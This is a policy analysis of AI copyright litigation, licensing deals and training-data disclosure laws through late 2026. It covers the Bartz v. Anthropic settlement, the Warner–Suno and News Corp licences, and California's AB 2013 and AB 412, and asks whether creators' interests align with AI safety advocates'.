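Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each book on an agreed list. The company is paying in four instalments from October 2025 to September 2027, the news site Silicon Canals reported. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Anthropic must also destroy the files it downloaded from LibGen and PiLiMi, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of the final judgment, and certify in writing that it has done so.

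In return, the owners give up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books. They can still sue over anything it did from August 25, 2025 onwards, and over its models' outputs from any date. Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from one of the authors' two law firms, stresses that the company received no licence for future training. This is a limited concession, because under Alsup's ruling Anthropic doesn't need a licence to train on a book it buys.

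Destroying the pirated files is a small burden for Anthropic, which does not have to delete or retrain any model. The company says it used nothing from LibGen or PiLiMi to train any model it has released commercially. Alsup had found that it trained some models on parts of those collections, so presumably it never released those models commercially.

### Authors and publishers share the money

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on July 20, 2026. According to her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), the list contained 482,460 works, and owners had claimed payment for 91.3% of them. Only 350 owners had validly opted out in time, withdrawing 1,802 works.

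Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about bad deals, calculates in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that about $3,127 remains for each claimed work after legal fees and other costs. If the publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher each get half, a little over $1,560, unless they have agreed on a different split. If the rights have gone back to the author, the author keeps the full amount. For educational books, the contract determines the split.

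Many authors resented the equal split. One writer complained that a publisher had failed to register three of her books, which excluded them, and would now take half the money for the two it did register. Publishers have a reasonable claim to some of the money, since they often own the exclusive right to print the book, and many contracts divide the proceeds of copyright lawsuits equally. A reader of the blog added that half is much more than an author's usual royalty. But an author with one book on the list could receive about $1,500, while Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles, could receive about $21 million, so authors and large publishers may disagree about whether the dispute with Anthropic is over. The session musicians suing their record labels have a similar complaint.

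Payment may take some time. Two law firms appealed over their exclusion from the fees, and a class member appealed over the treatment of unregistered books and the size of the payments.

### Eight days of revenue

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). That makes it possible to judge how heavy the penalty was:

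| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 listed works | $3,109 per work |
| $1.5 billion ÷ about 7 million pirated copies | $214 per copy |
| Share of the maximum damages for the listed works ($72.4 billion) | 2% |
| Days of revenue at the rate of July–September 2026 | 8 |
| Days of revenue at the rate of July–September 2025 | 99 |

The $1.5 billion settlement is still a significant expense for Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $567 million in the later quarter despite its revenue growth. But the last two rows show why copyright damages are a weak deterrent for a company growing this fast. The penalty depends on how many books the company copied, not on what it later earns from a good model. The settlement equaled more than three months' revenue when Anthropic agreed to it, but little more than a week's revenue a year later. A developer that expects its revenue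 to grow twelvefold in a year therefore has a good reason to copy books now and pay damages later.

The risk of a much larger award should still frighten companies, and after Bartz a developer would be foolish to download another pirate library. The maximum award for the listed works would have taken Anthropic about 13 years to earn at its 2025 rate, and more than a year even at its 2026 rate.

Alsup's ruling does not require AI companies to pay authors for a licence, though. HarperCollins had licensed books to a technology company for $5,000 each, shared between author and publisher, according to Publishers Weekly's *Anthropic Agrees to Pay $1.5 Billion to Settle Copyright Lawsuit*. At that price, licences for all the listed works would have cost $2.4 billion, more than Anthropic paid for pirating them. A second-hand copy costs far less than a licence or the settlement payment for a book,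 and its author earns nothing from the sale. The cheapest way to obey the ruling is therefore to buy used books in bulk and scan them.

Any frontier developer can afford to buy and scan millions of books, but a university laboratory or a small start-up may not be able to. The ruling might therefore hold back newcomers more than the companies whose models most worry safety advocates. Some advocates would see an advantage in that, because a government can supervise four or five developers more easily than fifty. But the ruling would not slow the leading developers. Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and the $1.5 billion settlement is less than 0.2% of that.

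### Meta, ROSS and OpenAI

Two days after Alsup's fair use ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided Kadrey v. Meta. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Meta's engineers had called LibGen "obviously pirated" in internal messages, but Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use on the evidence before him. Unlike Alsup, he treated the downloading as part of the training, so Meta avoided separate liability for it, which could have been very expensive. He left open a claim that Meta had also shared pirated books while downloading them.

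Chhabria was much more sympathetic to the authors' position than the result suggests. He thought that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal, because AI can flood the market with competing works, and he rejected Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. In his view, these authors lost because they offered too little evidence of market flooding, and future plaintiffs could win with better evidence. He expected that companies that really needed the books would find a way to pay for them.

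Neither decision binds other courts. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, sided with a rights holder in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ROSS had used case summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool, and the court held that this was not fair use. But the judges distinguished the tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains unsettled.

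ROSS had announced years earlier that it was closing, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. This is the clearest example here of a copyright suit stopping an AI developer, but it offers little encouragement for Ellen's plan, because ROSS was a small legal start-up that threatened only Westlaw's sales.

The most important open cases are against OpenAI and its partner Microsoft. By July 2025 a federal court in New York had combined 12 lawsuits, some from authors seeking a class action and others from news organisations, including the New York Times. The cases were still pending in November 2026, according to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). The oldest were filed in 2023, so the forum reader who expected lawsuits to be too slow was right about these. OpenAI's most advanced product was GPT-4 when the Times sued, and the company has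 since released GPT-6.2.

### Remedies that could slow development

A company that pays damages can keep training AI models, but two other remedies might interfere with its work. A court can issue an injunction ordering the company to stop infringing, and in its final judgment it can order the destruction of infringing copies and the equipment used to make them.

A plaintiff seeking an injunction has to meet a high standard. Since the Supreme Court's decision in eBay v. MercExchange (2006), a patent case whose test courts also apply to copyright, the plaintiff has had to show that money would not be an adequate remedy, and the judge also considers the public interest. Every licence a rights holder signs makes this harder to show, because it sets a price for using the work. A settlement at $3,000 a book does the same, to a lesser degree. Creators need to point to such deals to prove that AI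 companies are destroying a market for licences, so evidence that helps them win damages could also weaken their case for an injunction.

To have a model destroyed, a plaintiff would probably also need to show that the model itself contains copies of the works. In Bartz, Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models did, because the authors argued that the models had memorised their books in compressed form. But he considered the training fair use, so the models did not infringe and there was no basis for destroying them.

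At least one major plaintiff, the New York Times, has asked a court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that incorporate its articles. Its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft also sought a permanent injunction and billions of dollars in damages, and said the Times had first tried to negotiate commercial terms with the two companies. The request to destroy the models is probably meant mostly to improve the Times' bargaining position, although the judge could still grant it.

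Even a successful request might achieve less than safety advocates hope. OpenAI could train a replacement without the Times' articles, though this would be expensive and might take months. That would be a significant delay if the order covered its newest models, but an order covering only the models named in 2023 would barely affect the company. The most effective remedy would be a broad injunction against training on any unlicensed work, but the companies would probably respond as Chhabria predicted, by paying for licences and continuing to train.

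No major plaintiff in these cases seems to want AI training to end. The Bartz authors sought compensation for piracy, and Thomson Reuters wanted to protect a product from a competitor. Of the 54 objections and comments on the Bartz settlement, one asked for AI models to be deleted and another asked for an end to training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín dismissed both as beyond the scope of the settlement. Authors who claimed $3,000 are not necessarily happy with AI, since refusing the money would not have stopped AI training. One hundred authors and publishers opted out and have filed their own lawsuits, but the chance of winning up to $150,000 a book is enough to explain that.

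Ellen was right that creators would sue and that one of them could hurt a frontier developer. But so far the evidence favors the reader who said that payment would satisfy creators without making AI any safer. The lawsuits also needed safety donors less than Ellen expected. The court awarded the Bartz lawyers about $101.6 million for work that they valued at $27 million, and for fees that large, law firms will take strong piracy cases without a grant. They also have little reason to turn down a large settlement and hold out for an injunction. Donors who want to slow AI through the courts would have to find a plaintiff who will refuse to settle, and pay for the case through every appeal.

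## Licensing deals in music, film and news

Most large rights holders would rather be paid than win an order that stops AI training. A settlement like Anthropic's pays for past copying, but a licensing deal pays for future use, so the rights holder gains if the AI company does well. Safety advocates might reasonably worry that a studio or record label with such a deal will stop supporting rules that would cost its new partner money.

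Deals by Disney, Warner Music Group and News Corp give that worry only limited support. Disney's deal collapsed. Warner and News Corp are suing some developers that don't pay them, but none that do. There is no sign that any of the three gave up a position on AI safety for a deal, but none was a notable supporter of safety measures beforehand.

### How a licence creates a stakeholder

Licensing deals tie rights holders to AI developers most simply through recurring income. A publisher that receives a yearly fee wants the developer to stay solvent and renew the contract, but it has little reason to care whether the next model is delayed by six months. A publisher that receives a share of revenue has more reason to care, because a rule that delays the model also delays its payments. *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform* (Angelo, 2026) described the recent music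 licences as a way to turn AI companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

Equity ties a rights holder's interests to an AI developer's more closely than a fixed fee does. If a studio owns $1 billion of shares in a developer and a new safety law cuts the developer's value by 5%, the studio loses $50 million, even if the law has nothing to do with films. A studio on a fixed fee would lose nothing. Some deals use warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price. Bad news cuts the value of warrants by a larger percentage than the value of shares, because warrants pay off only if the shares rise above the set price.

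A rights holder that develops products with an AI company has its own launch dates to protect. In September 2026, Universal Music Group (2026) announced a licensing and product development agreement with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company. ElevenLabs will launch a platform where fans can remix songs by participating artists, and the two companies will develop audio tools for artists and songwriters.

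A rights holder can also become a customer and use the developer's tools in its own business. Like any other employer, it then benefits from better and cheaper models, although its staff may lose work to them.

Contract terms can restrict a rights holder directly. A settlement normally ends the lawsuit and releases the claims behind it. It could also include a promise not to criticise the other side, as commercial settlements commonly do. The published terms of the deals discussed here include no such promise, but the companies have published little more than summaries.

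Some deals may not be public. White's (2026) newsletter *Pay Us for Our Content* listed a report that the newspaper group Mediahuis had secretly made a €40 million deal with Google. If the report is right, people who read Mediahuis's opinions on AI rules had no way of knowing about the money.

### Disney and OpenAI

On December 11, 2025, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement that would let OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and its image tool use more than 200 Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars characters. Disney would invest $1 billion in OpenAI, receive warrants, become a major customer and give its staff ChatGPT, according to Roytburg (2025), in *OpenAI and Disney just ended the ‘war’ between AI and Hollywood*. OpenAI would pay for the characters entirely in warrants, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026).

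Matthew Sag, a copyright scholar at Emory University, told Roytburg that OpenAI was buying the right to produce certain pictures, not the right to train on them. He thought AI companies had a "very strong" case that they could train on unlicensed work. The companies are more exposed to what he calls the "Snoopy problem". Powerful image models tend to memorise some of their training images, and copyright protects a character itself, not just particular drawings of it. A new picture of Snoopy may therefore infringe even if nobody has drawn him in that pose before. A developer can filter requests and results to block such characters, or pay to license them.

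Disney was suing the image company Midjourney at the time. Sag thought the OpenAI deal was very bad for Midjourney because it made a paid licence look like the standard for a responsible AI company. The licence could therefore help Disney against Midjourney while tying Disney to OpenAI.

The partnership lasted just over three months. OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026 that it would discontinue Sora, and the two companies wound down the deal. They had never finalised it and no money had changed hands, according to The Express Tribune's *Disney’s $1B OpenAI deal collapses as Sora shutdown halts partnership* (2026).

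In August, Disney also partnered with TikTok on fan-made shorts featuring its characters (Lang 2026, *Disney And TikTok Partner On Fan-Made Shorts For Disney+*). In November, it announced a partnership with Adobe on generative models tailored to Disney's own properties, which the companies called "human-centered and artist-led" (Manfredi 2026, *Disney, Adobe Launch Strategic Partnership to Advance AI-Powered Storytelling*). *Disney, Adobe Partner On AI Tools To Automate Concept Art* (Lang 2026), a report on the trade site Cartoon Brew, contrasted the investment with Disney's continuing layoffs.

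There is no evidence that the OpenAI deal changed Disney's position on AI law. The White House published its framework four days before the partnership ended, and the Motion Picture Association, to which Disney belongs, welcomed the part about creators. But that part offered studios things they would have wanted with or without the deal. Disney also backed the NO FAKES Act in May, when it no longer had any prospect of OpenAI shares.

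Disney had no visible position on frontier safety to abandon, since the studios had apparently stayed out of the debates over SB 1047 and SB 53 before the deal. The deal is also a poor test of how equity affects a company's politics, because Disney never received any. A stake held for several years might have had more effect.

### Warner Music and Suno

Warner Music Group's partnership with Suno, an AI song-generation company, grew out of a lawsuit. eWeek's *Warner Music Ends Legal Battle With AI Firm Suno* reported that the two companies settled Warner's copyright claims in November 2025 without disclosing the financial terms. Suno agreed to retire its existing models and build new ones on licensed music, according to Constantin (2026) in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*. Suno also bought Songkick, a concert-listing service, from Warner, according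 to Suno's law firm, Latham & Watkins.

Warner's chief executive, Robert Kyncl, called the deal "a victory for the creative community" in Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno*. He said Warner's principles included letting artists and songwriters opt in before an AI company used their names, voices, likenesses or compositions in new AI songs. He did not say they could refuse to let Suno train on recordings Warner owned.

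The deal was still in force in late 2026. On September 9 Suno released its licensed models, called v6, and retired the old ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) quoted Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, as saying the company had trained v6 "entirely from scratch" on licensed music and user data, with nothing from Universal or Sony. By user data, Suno means customers' preferences between the two versions it makes of each song.

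Warner now has a direct interest in Suno's growth. Suno has more than 2 million paying subscribers, passed $300 million in annual recurring revenue by February, and raised money in June at a $5.4 billion valuation, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). Kyncl told staff that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from those subscribers, and that such income would grow as Spotify and others launched similar services.

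Other music companies have changed sides too. In April, Believe, which distributes music for independent artists, blocked songs made with Suno, and in September it became a Suno partner.

Universal and Sony, by contrast, were already suing Suno over its earlier models. In September they sued over v6 as well, arguing that Suno had indirectly trained it on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). Suno's own account leaves some room for this argument. It told Axios that v6 drew on technical lessons and preferences learned from its earlier models, and it has admitted taking training audio from YouTube.

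The music publisher Round Hill also sued in August, seeking damages that it thinks could exceed $1 billion, and said it did not intend to settle. It has sued Anthropic too. Safety donors would need a plaintiff that refuses to settle in order to slow AI through the courts, but Round Hill may not hold to that position, since it is easy to announce at the start of a case.

Warner has not become friendly to AI developers in general. In August 2026 it and Sony sued Anthropic for what they called "one of the largest and most blatant ongoing thefts of intellectual property". The following month, in a note to staff obtained by Axios, Kyncl described licensing as the company's "most effective lever" and said that legislation and litigation were still important (*Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters set to*, 2026).

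None of this shows whether the Suno deal changed Warner's position on AI law. Kyncl wrote the note ten months after the settlement, so identifying a change would require comparing it with Warner's testimony and lobbying reports from before November 2025. The labels' trade association, the RIAA, changed its tone on state AI laws between the moratorium vote in 2025 and its praise for the NO FAKES Act's progress in 2026. But the RIAA also represents Sony, which was still suing Suno. The White House's offer of a federal replica law explains the RIAA's change better than Warner's licence does.

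### News Corp, OpenAI and Meta

News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal, The Times of London and the book publisher HarperCollins. In May 2024 the company signed a licence with OpenAI worth more than $250 million over five years. In March 2026 News Corp announced that Meta would pay up to $50 million a year, for at least three years, to use its American and British news and archives in AI products (Tobitt, 2026, *News Corp CEO Robert Thomson warns AI companies scraping without paying*).

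Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, describes the company's approach to AI companies as a "woo and a sue strategy". He promised a discount for those that "hand themselves in" and a penalty for those that resist. News Corp is suing the AI search company Perplexity. The New York Times is likewise suing OpenAI and Microsoft while licensing its work to Amazon.

Both of News Corp's licences seem to have survived. Thomson told investors that the Meta deal "complements our partnership" with OpenAI and that the company was negotiating several more, according to CEOInterviews' *Robert Thomson on AI partnerships*. Katz (2026) reported in *News Corp CEO Warns of 'Slimy Sea of AI Slop'* that in August he threatened more lawsuits and hinted at more licences. News Corp was still demanding payment from the AI giants in November, according to a Times headline that White listed.

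Together the two licences should bring in about $100 million a year, or about 1% of News Corp's annual revenue, which AdNews' *News Corp posts record results as its pursues 'pilferers'* (2026) gives as $9.03 billion. Most of the fees should be profit, because the company has already paid for the reporting. At about $25 million a quarter, they equal roughly 11% of News Corp's net income from continuing operations for the June quarter. Tax would reduce that share, but a chief executive would still notice if the fees stopped.

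Thomson also describes News Corp as an "input company" that supplies AI developers, as chip-makers, data centres and power stations do. Suppliers usually want their customers' industry to grow. However, News Corp doesn't lose revenue as a chip-maker does when a developer cancels a training run, because its fee stays the same. News Corp would have more to lose if a developer failed or declined to renew its deal. It also has other plans with OpenAI, and Thomson said it would be "a proud launch partner" for advertising in ChatGPT.

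News Corp's views on AI law show no obvious change. Thomson kept denouncing AI companies after OpenAI began paying for a licence. This is also good business for someone who sells licences, because each lawsuit against a company that copies without paying makes a licence look cheaper to other AI companies. None of his remarks concern catastrophic risk, and there is no clear evidence that the company's position on it changed after May 2024.

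### Who gets the money

Companies receive most of this money first, and what individual creators get depends on what they own and what their contracts provide.

| Deal | Payment | Recipient | Individual creators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disney and OpenAI | Warrants, though the deal never closed | Disney | None reported |
| Warner and Suno | A share of Suno's revenue | Warner | Warner decides |
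| News Corp with OpenAI and Meta | About $100 million a year in total | News Corp | None reported |
| HarperCollins' licence for books | $5,000 per book | Publisher and author | Part of the fee |

Some HarperCollins authors shared in an AI licence, but there are no reports that journalists at its parent company, News Corp, did. Authors usually keep their copyrights, whereas newspapers and studios usually own what their employees produce and can license it without asking them. Hollywood's unions were unimpressed by Disney's deal with OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Disney Says It Will Find Ways to Peddle Slop Elsewhere* (2026).

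The record labels decide how to divide Suno's payments among their artists, and the partners have not disclosed which artists consented, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026).

A label and a musician can feel very differently about the same licence because the label is paid for many more recordings. Suppose an AI service pays $100 million a year for 10 million recordings, divided equally, or $10 per recording. A label with 2 million recordings receives $20 million. A singer's 50 recordings earn $500, which her label splits with her under her contract, perhaps after deducting an advance she has not yet earned back. A guitarist who played on ten of those recordings for a flat fee may get nothing, which is roughly what the American Federation of Musicians alleges in its lawsuit against the labels.

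The label loses less from competition from AI music. It already owns its old recordings, and the licence gives it a new way to earn from them. The singer and the guitarist depend more on new work, where AI music competes with them. Even after receiving their share, both could be worse off than if the AI service had never existed. Licensing income can therefore turn a catalogue owner into a partner of an AI company while the musicians in the catalogue remain hostile to the company.

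The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists sued Suno on September 1, alleging that it exploited their names and likenesses without consent. AIAIAI.FYI's *Creative & media* reports that The Chicks and 15 others joined in November and that the amended complaint also covers the licensed v6 models. The complaint relies on the right of publicity and an Illinois biometric privacy law, not copyright. Suno said the original claims had no merit. If the artists are right, a licence from a label will not protect Suno from such claims, because the label does not own their identities.

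Other artists like the technology. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, and he lets fans remix his songs on it. He thinks artists should help make AI good for music instead of "sitting on the sidelines complaining".

### Consent and collective bargaining

In June 2026 groups representing artists, songwriters and managers in North America, Europe and Australasia published an open letter about AI deals. The groups included the Music Artists Coalition, the Black Music Action Coalition and Britain's Ivors Academy. According to Houghton (2026), in *Global Artists Groups Demand Musicians Consent In AI Deals*, they complained that labels and publishers were telling artists already under contract that they would be opted into AI uses unless they objected, and were making broad AI clauses a condition of signing new artists.

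The groups asked every company in the AI music business to promise three things:

- no default opt-ins
- no forced AI clauses
- no use of an artist's work, voice or likeness without meaningful consent, fair pay and full transparency.

They also wanted each deal to specify what percentage goes to the creator, the label and the AI company, and they wanted artists to be able to refuse without being punished. Kyncl's promise of an opt-in for voices and compositions meets some of these demands, but it does not obviously cover training on recordings or tell artists what percentage they will get.

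The letter addresses labels and publishers as much as AI companies. It presents AI developers as negotiating partners and, as summarised, contains no demands that would restrict what they build.

Independent musicians have no label to negotiate for them and little bargaining power on their own. Antitrust law treats them as competing businesses. If thousands of them agreed on a minimum price for AI training, or refused to license anything until a developer met their terms, the developer could accuse them of running a cartel. Unions of employees have an exemption from these rules, but it generally does not cover the self-employed.

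The Protecting Working Musicians Act would create a limited exemption allowing independent artists to negotiate collectively with generative AI developers and streaming services. Representative Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, reintroduced it on May 21, 2026, and the Recording Academy supports it. In its March framework, the White House also asked Congress to consider collective licensing, though for rights holders in general.

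The act would give musicians more bargaining power only if developers needed their permission. If courts hold that AI training is fair use, a developer could ignore the group. A developer could also train on other musicians' work. If Suno's account of v6 is accurate, Suno built its best model without two of the three largest catalogues in the world, and independent musicians would struggle to withhold as much music. The act would also do little for a singer whose label owns her recordings.

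A strong organisation with staff and money for politics could make independent musicians more useful allies for safety advocates. But if that organisation depended on fees from AI developers, it would have the same interest in their success that Warner now has in Suno's.

### An alliance for "responsible" AI

Companies on the rights holders' side have set up their own organisation, the Alliance for Responsible Innovation in the Arts & Media (ARIAM). Victoria Furniss, who previously worked for Netflix and Warner, launched it in June 2026. Its members include Disney, Fox Entertainment, the BBC, ITV, Condé Nast, the Financial Times, the New York Times and Adobe, according to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Sony Music tritt Zusammenschluss für "Responsible AI" bei*. In September, shortly after suing Suno over v6, Sony Music became the first music company to join.

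ARIAM wants "human-centred" AI, respect for copyright, and laws and policies that protect both consumers and creativity. Sony's chief operating officer, Kevin Kelleher, said he fully shared its view that a healthy licensing market is the only basis for getting this right. ARIAM's members include The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, and Adobe, which sells generative AI. They do not agree on everything, but they share an interest in AI companies paying for what they use.

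The word "responsible" is weak evidence that ARIAM shares safety advocates' concerns. Its stated aims include nothing specific about catastrophic risk, and the members that Schwarzkopp names are all companies or broadcasters, not unions or authors' associations. ARIAM might support rules on training records or labelling, but it would have less reason to support a limit on the capabilities of a developer that pays its members.

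### Whether licensing makes AI safer

Licensing might benefit safety. A developer that pays for each work needs to know which works it has used, so licences should produce better records of training data. Warner agreed in June 2026 to buy Sureel AI, a company that aims to help rights holders get credit and payment when their work trains a model or contributes to its output, according to RTTNews' *Warner Music Group To Buy Sureel AI*. If that kind of tracing worked for large language models, safety researchers would want it too, because it might help them find which documents had taught a model something dangerous.

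A licence creates records for the two companies that sign it, but regulators and outside researchers have no right to see those records unless a law gives them one. The records also cover only the licensed material, while dangerous knowledge in a model may come from scientific papers and websites that nobody licensed.

Audit rights have similar limits. Royalty contracts often let the licensor inspect the other side's books, and a label would have good reason to ask an AI company for the same right. Whether Warner or News Corp got such a right is not public. Even if they did, their auditors would check payments and permitted uses. They would have no reason to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and if they found out by accident, confidentiality terms might stop them from reporting it.

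Contracts can also change what a developer does with its models. Suno retired every earlier model because it had promised Warner it would, and it has limited how many songs its subscribers can download. After Universal settled with Udio, another song generator, Udio confined users' songs to a "walled garden" and added filters and fingerprinting, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music settles Udio lawsuit, strikes deal for licensed AI music platform*. Warner got several models withdrawn by contract, while plaintiffs who have asked courts to order models destroyed have not had much success so far.

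Suno's withdrawal of its old models is a useful precedent because it shows that a developer can withdraw a model people depend on. But Warner wanted payment rather than weaker models. Suno also had ten months to prepare, and it replaced the old models with more capable ones on the same day.

The argument that licences discourage careless scaling is weaker. Sag told Roytburg that a developer could build an image or video model entirely from licensed data, but licensing enough text for a large language model would take "a billion" deals. Licensing is therefore least practical for the general-purpose language models that worry safety advocates most. The prices are also low for a frontier developer. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would take in $50 million, the price of a year of News Corp's journalism, in less than seven hours.

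The same fee would take a sixth of the annual revenue of a smaller company such as Suno, and a university laboratory could not pay it at all. Revenue-sharing deals are easier on small developers because the payments rise and fall with their income, but each developer still has to negotiate with many owners. Exclusive deals are worse for small developers. Sag expected developers to increasingly need data that nobody else has, and wrote that "Google has YouTube; OpenAI now has the Magic Kingdom". The Disney deal did not last, but the incentive to sign similar deals remains.

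Licensing costs probably favour the largest developers, which can afford the fees and offer rights holders valuable equity. If exclusive deals became common, the biggest rights holders would depend partly on income from the few companies that safety advocates most want to regulate.

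## Laws that make developers disclose their training data

Only the two companies that sign a licence can see from it which works went into a model, so everyone else depends on what the law makes developers disclose. Lawmakers in California, Washington and Brussels have mostly written separate disclosure rules for creators and safety advocates, and a document that satisfies one set of rules rarely contains much for the other group. Even so, people who hope for an alliance between the two groups often point to disclosure as their clearest shared interest.

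### California's public summary

AB 2013, which California passed in 2024, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have offered to Californians since January 2022. According to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the developer must publicly post a "high-level summary" of its training data in 12 categories. These include the sources or owners of the data, whether it contains copyrighted works or personal information, and how the developer acquired and cleaned it.

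The early summaries give little detail. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, gives OpenAI's summary as an example. It lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. A novelist cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI used her novel. Orr partly blames copyright lawsuits, which give developers a reason to reveal as little as possible, since a company that names a pirate library in its summary gives evidence to the owners of the books. This is a problem for safety advocates too, because the more money creators win in court, the more reason developers have to hide data that safety researchers would like to examine.

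xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law three days before it took effect, without waiting to see how the state would enforce it. A federal judge refused to suspend the law on March 4, 2026, because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December. The law remains in force in the meantime.

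### A right to ask about one's own work

AB 412 would have let the novelist ask about her book directly. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced it in February 2025. SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) sponsored it. The last version, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2025), as amended in June 2026, would have worked like this:

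1. The owner of a work fills in a form on the developer's website, proves her identity and gives the work's registration number at the U.S. Copyright Office.
2. The developer searches its training datasets and other records for exact or substantially similar copies. The search has to catch copies in a different file format, for example, or cropped images.
3. Within 30 days, the developer sends her a list of the works of hers that it found.
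4. If it doesn't, she can give notice that she intends to sue. The developer then has another 30 days to put things right. After that she can claim her actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and each day of delay counts as a violation.

The second 30-day period, which Bauer-Kahan accepted in the Senate, would have weakened the bill. A developer could have ignored every request until it received a notice, then answered and owed nothing.

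The bill would also have done less for its sponsors' members than their campaign suggested. It covered only works registered or indexed with the Copyright Office, plus some old sound recordings, but many illustrators never register their work. Actors rarely own the films they appear in, so the right to ask about a film would usually have belonged to a studio. When Bauer-Kahan presented the bill in March 2025, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, praised it for requiring "a list of the copyrighted works used to train the system", but under the final text each owner would have received a list of only their own works.

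The Assembly passed AB 412 by 45 votes to 16, and two Senate committees approved it. But a Senate committee held it back on August 13, 2026, so it never reached a vote of the full Senate. The two-year session has since ended, so supporters will need a new bill.

*AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, lists the bill's supporters, including the Writers Guild of America West, the Graphic Artists Guild, the state labour federation and more than 23,000 individuals. The list includes no organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk and none of the three groups that had sponsored SB 1047. Most opponents were technology and business associations, joined by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Creative Commons and Public Knowledge, which generally resist stronger copyright controls online. Public Knowledge signed the safety groups' letter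 to the US Senate three months later. If the safety groups had backed AB 412, they would have been opposing one of their allies.

The U.S. Senate's *TRAIN Act* (2025) would let a copyright owner subpoena a developer if she swears that she believes in good faith that it trained a generative model on her work. A court clerk would issue the subpoena without a judge first weighing the evidence. The developer would have to hand over copies of her works from the training data, or records that identify them with certainty. She couldn't demand anyone else's works, and she couldn't show what she receives to others without authorisation.

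If the developer doesn't comply, a court will presume that the developer copied the work unless the developer proves otherwise. This is a smaller penalty than it seems, because a developer can admit copying and still argue fair use, as Meta did when it won against 13 authors.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office says the procedure is modelled on one used in internet piracy cases. Blackburn sponsors the bill with Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, and others. Two House members introduced a companion bill in January 2026. Neither version appears to have reached a vote, and both will lapse when this Congress ends.

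### What each group would receive

Safety advocates mostly want documents about what a model can do and what precautions its developer takes, including those against theft of the model. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to publish some of this.

Suppose AB 412 and the TRAIN Act have passed, and a large developer offers a chatbot in California and the European Union. The developer trained it on novels, song lyrics and virology papers, including some on how viruses become more transmissible. A novelist wants to know whether the developer used her book, and a safety researcher wants to know whether the chatbot learned hazardous biology.

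| Document | Who receives it | What the novelist learns | What the safety researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 summary | The public | That the data includes copyrighted books | Perhaps that it includes scientific papers, and how the developer cleaned it |
| AB 412 reply | The owner who asked | Whether the developer found her book | Nothing, unless a science publisher asks and shares the reply |
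| TRAIN Act records | The owner with a subpoena | Whether the developer used her book | Nothing, because the owner must keep them confidential |
| EU training-content summary | The public | The main sources, which may include a dataset she can search | Perhaps the names of scientific websites |
| SB 53 safety documents | The public | Nothing about her book | How the company tests for biological risks, and a summary of the results |
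| EU safety report | The EU's AI Office | Nothing about her book | The full results, if she works for the regulator |

The most useful overlap is probably the information on data cleaning. A developer that removed the most dangerous virology papers before training should describe this in its AB 2013 summary, and safety researchers would want to know it. But a single sentence might satisfy the law, and researchers could not check whether the filter had worked.

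Under AB 412, a publisher of virology journals could ask a developer about thousands of papers in one request. The bill doesn't require copyright owners to keep the reply secret, so the publisher could pass it to the researcher, who would then know which of the publisher's papers the developer had used. To find out whether the chatbot could guide an untrained person through a dangerous experiment, she would still need test results, which would not help the novelist.

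The two groups also need different rules about who sees the information. The novelist has no reason to mind if the public learns that the developer copied her book. But a public list of the papers from which a model learned the most about making viruses more dangerous could help someone make such a virus, so a careful safety advocate would want the developer to give that list to a regulator in confidence. A single law could serve both groups, but it would have to provide for both public and confidential disclosure.

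### The EU code and its separate chapters

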